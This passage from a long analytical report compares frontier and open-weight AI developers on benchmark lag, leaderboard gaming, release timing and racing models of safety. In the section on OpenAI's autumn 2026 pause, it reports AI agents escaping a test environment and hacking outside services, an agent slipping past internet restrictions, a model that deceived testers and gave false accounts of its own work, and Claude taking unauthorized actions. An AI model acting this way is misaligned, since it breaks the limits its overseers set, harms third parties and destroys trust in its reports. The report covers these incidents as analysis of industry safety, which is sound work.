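Epoch's averages suggest the gap has changed little or widened slightly. Its October 2025 estimate, covering the period since January 2023, was three months, or about 7 points. For early 2026, the estimate was four months, or 8 points, with a likely range of 7 to 11 points. The gap on any given day depends heavily on who released a model last. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, it was 6 points behind the best closed model on Epoch's index. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 8 points.

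The gap on Epoch's index had narrowed to 5 points by 1 September, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). On the Artificial Analysis index, the top four models that day were closed and the next four were open or due to be. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, matched a score on that index that the leaders had reached 64 days earlier. This lag was shorter than those of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (71 days), DeepSeek-R1 (130 days) and Kimi K3 (95 days) at release.

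In late 2026, the best of the smaller developers are about three months behind the leaders on broad indices, and they have been roughly this close since 2024. These figures leave out the leaders' unreleased models, so the gap between what the developers have built may be wider.

### Longer tasks and unfamiliar tests

The followers look closer to the leaders on broad indices than on some of the more demanding tests. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Here is how it compared with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April.

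| Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| Fixing reported software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 |
| Cybersecurity puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 70.5 |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 was nearly level in mathematics and science, but about half as good at rewriting programs. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

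Unlike the easier tests, PortBench requires a long piece of work, and CAISI has never published it, so no developer could have trained for it. GLM-5.2 also did badly on the cybersecurity puzzles, which are public, so secrecy can't explain the whole gap, but it probably explains some of it. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private data and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Epoch suspects that developers of open models train more aggressively towards the public tests.

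The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evidence that task length separately affects the gap. On narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, which put it four months behind. On longer exercises, in which a model has to work its way through a simulated network, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which put it seven months behind. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for earlier open models, so the followers were catching up here as well. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

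The followers also lagged outside cybersecurity, which might be a special case because some developers may care about it less than others. They were about seven months behind at understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a test of visual and spatial reasoning listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Scores on that test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If they rose steadily, seven months was worth about 36 percentage points, a gap that anyone using a model to help assemble furniture would notice.

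A lag in months can be turned into a difference in what a model can do for its users. Mozilla fitted a curve to METR's measurements of how long a task each model can complete. It estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind and that the length of task closed models can manage was doubling every 5.5 months. The closed models' advantage is then

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74.

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about 12 hours. An open model 4.4 months behind would therefore succeed half the time on tasks of about 7 hours. Users would see little difference between the two on hour-long jobs but a large one when handing over a whole day's work.

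Mozilla also estimated that open models were improving faster, with the length of the tasks they could complete doubling every 3.9 months. At those rates, they would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla has campaigned for open software for decades and would like this to be true, and the forecast for 3 December is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating trends like this.

Coding could be an exception to the pattern. Interconnects predicts that open models will stay close there, because developers can train on a lot of public code and automatically check whether a program works. But GLM-5.2 was far behind on PortBench, which is a coding test. The prediction fits the bug-fixing results better than the results on longer programming work.

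### What people notice when they compare answers

Users can only react to a quality gap they can see, and an experiment from the months after GPT-4's launch showed how easily they can miss one. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers, a simple form of distillation. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

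In more targeted tests, however, the imitators closed little or none of the gap between the original open models and ChatGPT on tasks that the training answers didn't heavily cover. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy, and the raters had mostly judged the style. Adding more imitation data didn't help much, but starting from a more capable model did.

The experiment doesn't show that distillation fails today, because the imitators had at most 13 billion parameters and developers now have much better methods. Its finding about raters is less dated. Within weeks, a small developer could produce a model that looked nearly as good as ChatGPT, and most people who tried it for a few minutes wouldn't have known what was missing. The perceived gap at the time was much smaller than the measured one, which weakens the case that GPT-4's launch made every smaller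 chatbot embarrassing.

Developers learned to prepare for LMArena's votes, even though the site collects them in huge numbers and hides the models' names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. It counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release. Developers can also use the site's data to learn what voters like. The paper estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all that data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%.

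Publishing only the best of many results raises a score even when none of the versions is better than the others. If Meta's 27 versions had been equally good, and luck in the voting typically moved a rating by 10 points either way, the highest of the 27 ratings would have been about 20 points too high on average. In early 2025 perhaps 65 points separated the first and tenth models, so 20 points could be worth about three places. A startup that submitted one version would not get this advantage.

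LMArena disputed the study, saying that the paper contained factual errors, that any developer could submit models for private testing, and that it wasn't unfair if some chose to submit more than others. LMArena is right that the rules were open to everyone, but a small developer is unlikely to have 27 versions to test. Votes cast after a model's release should remove most of the effect of luck, but they won't remove the benefit of having tuned the model to please voters.

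Meta's own launch showed how large that benefit can be. In April 2025 it advertised a rating that put Llama 4 Maverick second on the leaderboard, but the rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and that differed from the one people could download. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it ranked around 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed its policies. Meta is not a small developer, but it was behind at the time and had a strong reason to look closer to the leaders than it was.

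Blind votes also don't capture the effect of a famous name. Most people know which chatbot they are using, and they may trust an answer more, or forgive a mistake more easily, because it comes from OpenAI. Longpre, the doctoral researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that people would use cheap models they run themselves for everyday tasks but still turn to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for important work. If so, a smaller developer with an equally good model could still lose the most valuable customers.

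### What buyers can learn from published results

Careful buyers look at test results instead of trying a chatbot for a few minutes, but the first results they see usually come from the developer, who chooses the tests. In DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched models released about two months earlier. CAISI, using tests it had chosen in advance, found V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's tests and got the same result, so the company doesn't seem to have invented its numbers. But V4 Pro did much better on the tests DeepSeek reported than on several it didn't, such as a non-public set of abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro solved 46% and GPT-5.5 solved 79%.

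The larger gap that CAISI found seems to be real for the kinds of work it tested. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, so readers may wonder whether it wanted Chinese models to look weak. But its eight-month figure matches the lag on private benchmarks in *How far behind are open models*, and CAISI also credited GLM-5.2 with being ahead of every other open model.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 prompted a similar argument in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5, then the top-rated model, on 12. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world. The British and American institutes then tested its hacking skills together and found it significantly below the newest leading models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Buyers could find good evidence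 for and against K3 being almost level with the leading models, depending on the work they had in mind.

Academic researchers usually have nothing to sell, but most of their studies come out too late to settle such questions. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that evaluated language models. The typical age of the newest model in each publication more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, then fell slightly. Among the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after that successor was out. The paper also cites Kim and colleagues (2026), who analyzed 5,343 medical papers and found that the newest model tested was typically 14.2 months old.

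Slow journals only partly explain why studies test outdated models. Among journal articles that appeared after a newer model had come out, about four in five were already out of date when the journal received them. Preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for a journal, tested models about 109 days younger. Even so, much of the delay occurs while researchers choose a model, run the study and write it up.

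Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured the lag in ability rather than time. They found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, and could place the models in 12,668 of them on Epoch's index. The typical paper tested models about 10 points below the best one available at the time, and the gap was growing by 4 points a year. Some researchers used an old model, and others used a cheaper version of a new one, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available.

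The 10-point figure depends on some guesswork, because fewer than a fifth of the papers available in full gave the date of the test. In the 746 papers that gave a date and had a model on the index, the typical shortfall was only 3.5 points. Researchers who record dates may take more care to use recent models, so the true figure for the whole literature is probably between the two. If it is near 10, the typical academic paper tests a model further behind the frontier than the best free model was in early 2026.

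Many readers won't realise this. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the researchers had switched reasoning on, which can greatly change the results.

These delays can shrink the perceived gap. Suppose a hospital compares a journal article about a leading company's model with a smaller developer's announcement from last week. The article describes a model that is more than a year old, while the announcement reports a new model's results on tests the developer chose. The smaller developer may appear to be ahead when it is six months behind. A study of the smaller developer's old model would instead make the gap look wider. Z.ai released GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 within about four months, so almost any journal article about one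 of them would be out of date when it appeared.

### Which developers are close enough to react

Whether a three-month gap is small depends on how often a developer can release models. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, announced K3 in July and released K3.1 Pro in November, so it is about one release behind the leaders on broad indices. When OpenAI or Anthropic launches a model, Moonshot can hope to match it with the model it is already developing. A launch is most likely to make a developer hurry when it is this close behind.

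Z.ai releases a model about every two months and lags by three to seven months, depending on the task. It would need two or three releases to match a new leader, but it can show some progress quickly. DeepSeek looked further behind in April, at eight months by CAISI's estimate, and it releases major models less often. But its V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price, on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared their costs. A buyer who cares about price may accept a quality gap that would otherwise rule the model out.

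These three companies have less money and computing power than OpenAI, but they are hardly struggling. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, and by July 2026 investors valued the company at about $65 billion, more than 600 times that revenue and roughly nine times its value when it went public in January. Investors evidently didn't think it had fallen permanently behind the American leaders.

These developers' closest rivals are often one another. In late April 2026, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro each scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Only two points separated the three open-weight developers, so any of them could have taken the open-weight lead with its next model. A launch by one of them would threaten the others' sales more directly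 than a launch by OpenAI, whose customers are already paying for a better model.

Below this group, the gaps widen quickly. Reflection's Beam came out far behind the best open-weight model, which was behind the closed leaders. Another OpenAI launch makes little difference to the rank of a developer that far behind. When Mistral released Medium 3 in May 2025, it was about 12 points behind OpenAI's o3 on Epoch's index, although the uncertainty about that score was large. University groups and startups that can't afford large-scale training are even further behind. A launch is more likely to change what they build on than when they release their models. Discouragement, which economists found in lagging British industries, is a more plausible response than a rush to catch up.

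How much a launch affects the close followers also depends on what the new model is better at. If it improves on short questions, it will barely affect them, because their customers can hardly tell the models apart on those. If it can handle two days of programming instead of one, it threatens the business they have just entered. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argued in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's famous R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. Customers who pay for such work quickly find out when a model fails at it, so shortcomings are easiest to see in the models of the companies that have the most to gain from catching up.

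## Whether smaller developers' release dates follow the leaders' launches

Moonshot and Z.ai are close enough to the leaders that they could respond to a launch by releasing their next model earlier than planned. We have to judge whether developers like these do so from their release dates, which may depend on factors unrelated to rivals. Hardware failures repeatedly delayed the ChatGLM group in 2022, and a chip shortage helped delay DeepSeek's R2. Companies also plan around conferences, public holidays and the money they have left.

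### Counting the releases that follow a launch

One way to look for a reaction is to count how many smaller developers release models soon after a leader's launch, and compare the count with what luck would produce. Suppose the leaders launch six models in a year, and that a reaction would show up within 14 days. If these 14-day windows don't overlap, they cover 84 days, or 23% of the year. Suppose also that smaller developers release 40 models that year on dates that have nothing to do with the leaders. About 9 of the 40 should fall inside the windows anyway. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from 9, is

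√(40 × 0.23 × 0.77) ≈ 2.7.

Fifteen or more releases would fall inside the windows by chance only about 3% of the time, so a count that high would suggest that developers were responding to the launches.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) studies how share prices move when AI companies launch models. Its list of launch dates can also be used to check whether smaller developers' releases follow the leaders' launches. The list covers 29 launches by five "frontier" companies (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and 36 by other developers, all between March 2024 and March 2026.

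In a sample of 22 launches by other developers, nine came in the 14 days beginning with a launch by one of the five leading companies. Those five launched something every three and a half weeks on average, so the 14-day windows cover a little over 40% of the calendar. If the dates were unrelated, nine or ten of the 22 launches would have fallen inside them. Nine launches also came in the 14 days before a frontier launch, and some launches belong to both groups. If developers were hurrying to answer the leaders, more of them should have released models just after a frontier launch than just before one.

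The list's split between frontier and "other" developers doesn't match the split between large and small ones. The "other" group includes very large companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and ByteDance, while DeepSeek counts as a frontier company although it had far less money than the other four. If DeepSeek is moved to the "other" group, eight of that group's 26 launches fall inside the windows, compared with about ten expected by chance. The result therefore doesn't depend on DeepSeek's classification.

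A sample this small could easily miss a modest reaction. Chance would rarely produce a count of 15 out of 22, but to reach it, frontier launches would have had to draw in about two-fifths of the releases that would otherwise have come at some other time. If one developer in ten moved its date, these figures wouldn't show it. The list also includes only flagship models, and a developer under pressure may find it easier to rush out a small update.

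The sample doesn't show an unusual number of releases just before the leaders' launches, as it would if developers had reacted in advance. Investors seem to have anticipated some launches, since Borri and colleagues found that the companies whose shares are most sensitive to AI use began to outperform the least sensitive ones before the frontier launches. Rivals could anticipate launches too, and a developer afraid of being overshadowed might release its model a few days before the leader does. A test that looks only at the days after a launch would miss this.

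### Holidays and conferences

Even a clear cluster of releases after a launch wouldn't prove that developers were reacting to it, because the same cause can move several release dates at once. A new generation of chips reaches many companies in the same season. When researchers publish a useful training method, several teams may finish models that use it at about the same time. Technology companies also like to launch products at conferences scheduled months ahead.

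Conference schedules explain several of the launches on the list. Amazon announced its Nova 2 models at its re:Invent conference on 2 December 2025, the day after DeepSeek released V3.2. The test counts this as following a leader's launch, but Amazon could hardly have moved the conference in response. IBM launched its Granite 3.0 models at a conference on 21 October 2024, a day before Anthropic released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In May 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o one day before Google presented Gemini 1.5 Flash at its annual developer conference. If either company chose its date with the other in mind, it was probably OpenAI.

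The most striking cluster of releases came in January 2025. DeepSeek released R1, whose success put pressure on OpenAI, on 20 January. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, launched Doubao 1.5 Pro two days later. R1 alarmed American investors on 27 January, and Alibaba launched Qwen2.5-Max the next day. The two larger companies may have been responding to DeepSeek, but they may also have wanted to release their models before Lunar New Year on 29 January, when much of China stops work for about a week. Another cluster preceded the holiday in February 2026, after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6.

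| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preceding frontier launch | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February |
| ByteDance | Doubao 1.5 Pro, 22 January | Doubao-Seed-2.0, 14 February |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Max, 28 January | Qwen3.5, 16 February |
| Lunar New Year | 29 January | 17 February |

Alibaba launched its model on the eve of the holiday in both years. The preceding frontier launch came eight days earlier in 2025 and eleven days earlier in 2026. Two years are too few to establish a pattern, but the holiday explains Alibaba's dates better than the rival launches do. A team has good reason to finish before the break, and people with a week off have time to try a new chatbot.

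Lunar New Year may also explain the timing of GLM-5, which Z.ai released on 12 February 2026, a week after Claude Opus 4.6. MiniMax released M2.5 the same day, five days before the holiday, so GLM-5's date is weak evidence of a response to Opus.

R1 could still have affected the January releases without changing their dates. Alibaba could have planned for months to launch on the 28th, then changed its prices, its publicity or the benchmarks it emphasised after seeing the reaction to R1. Establishing that would require internal messages or accounts from people involved, such as the insiders who described how rumours about Anthropic had brought ChatGPT's release forward. No comparable evidence has come to light about Doubao 1.5 Pro or Qwen2.5-Max. ByteDance and Alibaba are also much larger than DeepSeek, so even a proven reaction would show large companies following a smaller one.

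The order was different again in April 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on the 20th, three days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. Moonshot could not have been reacting to the launch itself, though it may have heard that one was coming. Because companies announce models so often and several work to similar timetables, nearly every less famous launch falls within a week or two of a famous one. The week of GPT-4's release in March 2023 was an early example.

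### The rush to build on a new model

There are far more data on the smallest developers. Hugging Face is a website where anyone can publish an open-weight model, and many of the models there are derivatives, modified versions of someone else's base model. When a company releases a popular base model, many people start adapting it at once and compete for the same audience. Liu, Kang and Yang studied whether those who publish early get more attention in *Racing to Release* (2026).

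The researchers collected records of more than 2.5 million public models in February 2026. They picked the 100 most downloaded base models released in each month of 2024 and tracked the derivatives published within a year of each one. They left out derivatives with fewer than five likes and fewer than five downloads, which were probably spam or from automated accounts. That left 66,935 derivatives of 805 base models, or about 83 for each base model.

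For every derivative, they recorded the number of days since the base model's release, which they call the maturation period. They measured crowding by counting how many derivatives of the same base model came out in the same week. The outcome was the number of likes the derivative had received from Hugging Face users. After allowing for how often people had downloaded the derivative and its base model, they estimated that

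log(likes) changes by −0.0011 for each day of delay, and by −0.0665 × log(number of derivatives that week).

A model that came out 100 days later had about 10% fewer likes, and one that came out a year later had about a third fewer. Doubling the number of competitors in the same week was associated with about 4.5% fewer likes. When Liu and colleagues analysed each month's base models separately, they found that later models had fewer likes in 11 of the 12 months. Crowding had a negative effect in 10 months, but it was statistically significant in only seven.

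One sentence in the paper reverses the first result by linking "shorter release timing" with a penalty. The coefficient is negative for each day of delay, so models released sooner did better, as the abstract also says.

This gives small developers a motive to hurry after a big open launch, but the study doesn't show that they do, because it doesn't compare how often people published before and after a launch. A derivative can't be published before its base model exists, so every model in the sample follows a launch by definition. The study's maturation period also differs from the maturation time in the pre-emption model, because it starts when the base model is released, not when work on the derivative begins. Somebody who publishes a derivative 300 days after the base model may have started work on day 298.

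The advantage of being early may also be smaller than it looks. Liu and colleagues could see how many likes each model had in February 2026, but not when it had received them. A derivative released eleven months after its base model had eleven fewer months to collect likes than a derivative of the same model released immediately, so the study can't separate the effect of releasing later from the effect of having less time on the site. Allowing for downloads, which also build up over time, helps somewhat but is unlikely to remove the problem.

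Likes do not measure technical quality either, as Liu and colleagues warn. A mediocre model may get many likes because it was the first to run on a laptop.

The crowding result complicates the advice to publish quickly. Taken at face value, it implies that halving the number of competitors helps about as much as releasing 42 days earlier. A developer that expects the number of competitors to halve within six weeks would therefore do slightly better to wait. A smaller developer thinking of launching a few days after OpenAI might reason the same way, though journalists' attention probably works differently from likes on Hugging Face.

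Paying customers also move quickly from one model to another. Borri and colleagues found in OpenRouter data that only about 37% of the ten models processing the most text at a given time were still in the top ten eight weeks later. The companies behind the models were much more stable, with about 73% keeping their place. If a model's popularity fades within two months whatever its developer does, releasing new models regularly may matter more than timing any one release. Moonshot, which released a new model every three or four months in 2026, seems to work this way.

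### When OpenAI stopped for a while

An unexpected delay to a leader's next model provides another test of whether launches make smaller developers hurry. In the pre-emption example, a lower risk of being beaten made it worth waiting longer, so a developer that feared OpenAI's next model should use the extra time to improve its own. A developer that mainly wants attention might instead release immediately, while the leader has nothing new to show. Smaller developers should therefore release fewer models during the delay if they mainly fear being beaten, and more if they mainly want attention.

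OpenAI gave its rivals such an opportunity in autumn 2026, for reasons unrelated to competition. There were signs of trouble as early as July, when its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) were still on hold in mid-August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also slowed work on its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. It still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

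On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). It also expected to have to pause again.

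The news three days later that OpenAI had cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra mattered more for the next few weeks. The model was meant to power ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in tests the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had sometimes given a false account of its own work. OpenAI decided to work on making its next models safer instead of releasing this one. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company was training its most capable models again by 24 October, so the stoppage had lasted less than five weeks.

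These decisions affected competitors differently. 北京商报 noted that the training pause applied to internal research, while ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers continued as usual. A smaller developer still had to compete with GPT-6 Astra, which was only a few weeks old. The pause could delay later OpenAI models, but a rival might not notice that for months. Cancelling GPT-6.1 immediately removed a launch that could have overshadowed anything a smaller company released in October.

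At least two smaller developers released major models in the weeks after the news about GPT-6.1. Reflection announced Beam a week after the news, on 5 October, and released it for download on 16 October. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was also available by October.

Beam is the most interesting of these because it came out much earlier than FutureSearch had forecast, as we would expect if Reflection had seen an opening and taken it. However, Reflection must have had the model almost finished before OpenAI cancelled anything, because a model of Beam's size takes months to train. Reflection's enormous computing bills and missed target were also reason enough to release it as soon as it worked. And a new closed model from OpenAI would have taken few of the customers Reflection was after.

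Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about when its earlier releases would have suggested. If Moonshot used OpenAI's absence to hurry, or to spend longer on its model, the effect was too small to disrupt this pattern. The release dates are the only evidence available for Moonshot and Z.ai, and both dates can be explained without OpenAI.

A delay would be even harder to detect, because most developers don't announce release dates far in advance. If a developer quietly decided in October to spend another two months on its model, outsiders wouldn't know. Releases didn't obviously slow down or speed up that autumn, but there were too few of them to rule out either.

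The shock from OpenAI's trouble was also limited because the other leaders could still launch models. Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), but it had resumed most of it by September and released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. A developer that worries about being overshadowed gains little from one leader's cancelled launch when another leader may launch something the same month.

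### Catching up with a leader that has halted

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) models how much a follower could gain if a leader stood still, though for countries rather than smaller developers. It considers how long the United States could pause AI development before a rival caught up, which depends on where the rival's progress comes from.

In the model, a follower improves in two ways. It does its own research, which adds a fixed amount, a, each month. It also learns from the leader, and this closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. Gan calls this second process diffusion, and distillation is one form of it. While the gap is G, the follower therefore moves at a speed of a + δG. If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the follower catches up after

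(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

months. The follower slows down as it gets closer, because there is less and less left to learn from the leader.

The table shows how a follower's gap would shrink after the leader halts, measured in months of progress at the old speed. The hypothetical follower starts three months behind, as the best smaller developers were in late 2026, and has been keeping pace with the leader. In one column, all the follower's progress comes from its own research. In the other, four-fifths of its initial progress comes from learning from the leader.

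| Months since the leader halted | Gap if the follower relies on its own research | Gap if it learns mostly from the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

A follower that does all its own research needs three months to catch up, and one that depends on the leader needs six. The two hardly differ in the first month. So if OpenAI had been the only leader and had stopped improving for a month, its three-month lead would have shrunk by about a third on either assumption.

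The figure of four-fifths comes from Gan's own example, in which the follower starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up. He took both numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measuring them, and calculated how much of the follower's progress must come from diffusion, or learning from the leader, for both to be true. If the follower still takes 12 months to catch up, diffusion accounts for 58% of its progress when it starts eight months behind and 94% when it starts four months behind. In a more detailed version of the example, where research speeds up as models improve, the figure is 81%.

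The lag of Moonshot's models shrank, as the calculation predicts, though probably by coincidence. It was 31 days shorter when K3.1 Pro came out in November than when K3 came out in July, about the reduction a month's halt would produce. But by early December the lag had grown back to about three months because Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2. A pause in OpenAI's training would also take longer than this to affect the models it was selling.

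Gan's model assumes that the follower learns from everything the leader has developed, which needs changing for smaller companies because a startup can distil only from models it can use. When a leader pauses training but keeps selling its current model, followers can go on learning from that model and close the gap. If the leader instead keeps training but withholds the new model, followers can't learn much from it, and the gap between the leader's best model and theirs may grow even though the gap between released models doesn't. That autumn, OpenAI gave followers time by stopping its training, but it also deprived them of a new model to copy by cancelling GPT-6.1.

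A leader can slow down and still stay ahead of a follower that depends on it. In Gan's simplest version, the follower never overtakes as long as the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. With the numbers in the right-hand column, that minimum speed is a fifth of the leader's old speed. If the leader dropped to half speed, its lead would shrink towards about 1.1 months and stay there. The follower's releases would then slow too, since it would have less to learn between models.

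Smaller developers' release dates can follow the leaders' launches without anyone feeling hurried, because smaller developers can learn from a launch and release improved models once they have done so. Such releases might arrive two to six months after the launch, far outside a 14-day window. Looking for them would require much longer windows, but one of the leaders launches a model every three or four weeks, so those windows would cover the entire calendar.

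## Whether hurried releases are worse in quality and safety

A developer can respond to a rival's launch without changing its planned release date. It can skip a round of testing to make time for a new feature, or release a model on schedule when it would otherwise have delayed it to fix problems. We can't see either response in release dates, so we have to look at the models and how carefully their developers made them.

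### Why racing makes teams less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

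A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that they all choose the same s. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But it would have won one race in n anyway, where n is the number of teams, and it now runs an extra risk of ε in those races. That costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

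s = μ / (en),

and teams take every precaution if this comes to more than 1. Adding teams lowers s because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by being careless.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows the capabilities of all the teams. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1.

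| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions the weaker it is. With three teams, it chooses a safety level equal to a third of its capability, so teams with capabilities of 1.8 and 0.6 choose safety levels of 0.6 and 0.2. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, because if it chose a higher one, the runner-up could win by taking no precautions.

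When enmity is low, however, sharing information about rivals can make the race safer than keeping it private. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the relative importance of skill (μ) at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

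When a launch includes published test scores, everyone learns what the leader can do, which moves the industry towards the right-hand column of the table. In this example, that knowledge makes a large difference with two teams and almost none with five. By 2026 far more than five developers were competing, so the number of rivals probably mattered more than what any one launch revealed.

The model supports the worry that developers who are behind cut the most corners. In the model, however, their carelessness is mostly harmless, because the most capable team always wins and only the winner's AI is built. In reality, developers who are behind also release their AI systems, and people use them. On the other hand, a bad chatbot from a small company is not a worldwide disaster, and much of the damage falls on the company itself.

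Enmity probably also differs between developers, although the model uses the same e for every team. A startup that will go bankrupt if a rival wins has an e close to 1, while a large company with other sources of income can survive coming second. If so, a startup has another reason to take risks, even when it is as capable as its rivals.

### The prize and the shared danger

A developer may race because it wants to win, or because most of the danger it creates falls on others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate these motives. Gan models several identical laboratories during a period in which AI increasingly automates its own development. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all, and laboratories that finish earlier have a better chance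 of winning a commercial prize.

A laboratory will accept another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk over the whole period. The smallest reduction that will persuade a racing laboratory to take another month is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is their monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of everything at stake, and κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning. Gan's main example has three laboratories, with r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at a half. The formula gives 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all three laboratories, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough, because none would fall behind the others by waiting.

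In the example, Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe when everyone races, a figure from an AI Futures Project scenario. Gan then removes the reasons for racing one at a time.

| Situation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 75% |
| They still compete for the prize, but each counts all the danger its own research adds | 33% |
| Finishing early no longer helps to win the prize, but each counts only a third of the danger | 12% |
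| One rule sets the pace for all three | 6% |

Removing the competition for the prize closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it happens first, but only 39% if it happens second. The order matters because the two reasons for the gap multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger acts as if every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, were three times as large. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for about 65% of the gap. If racing instead carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the prize's share falls to 44%.

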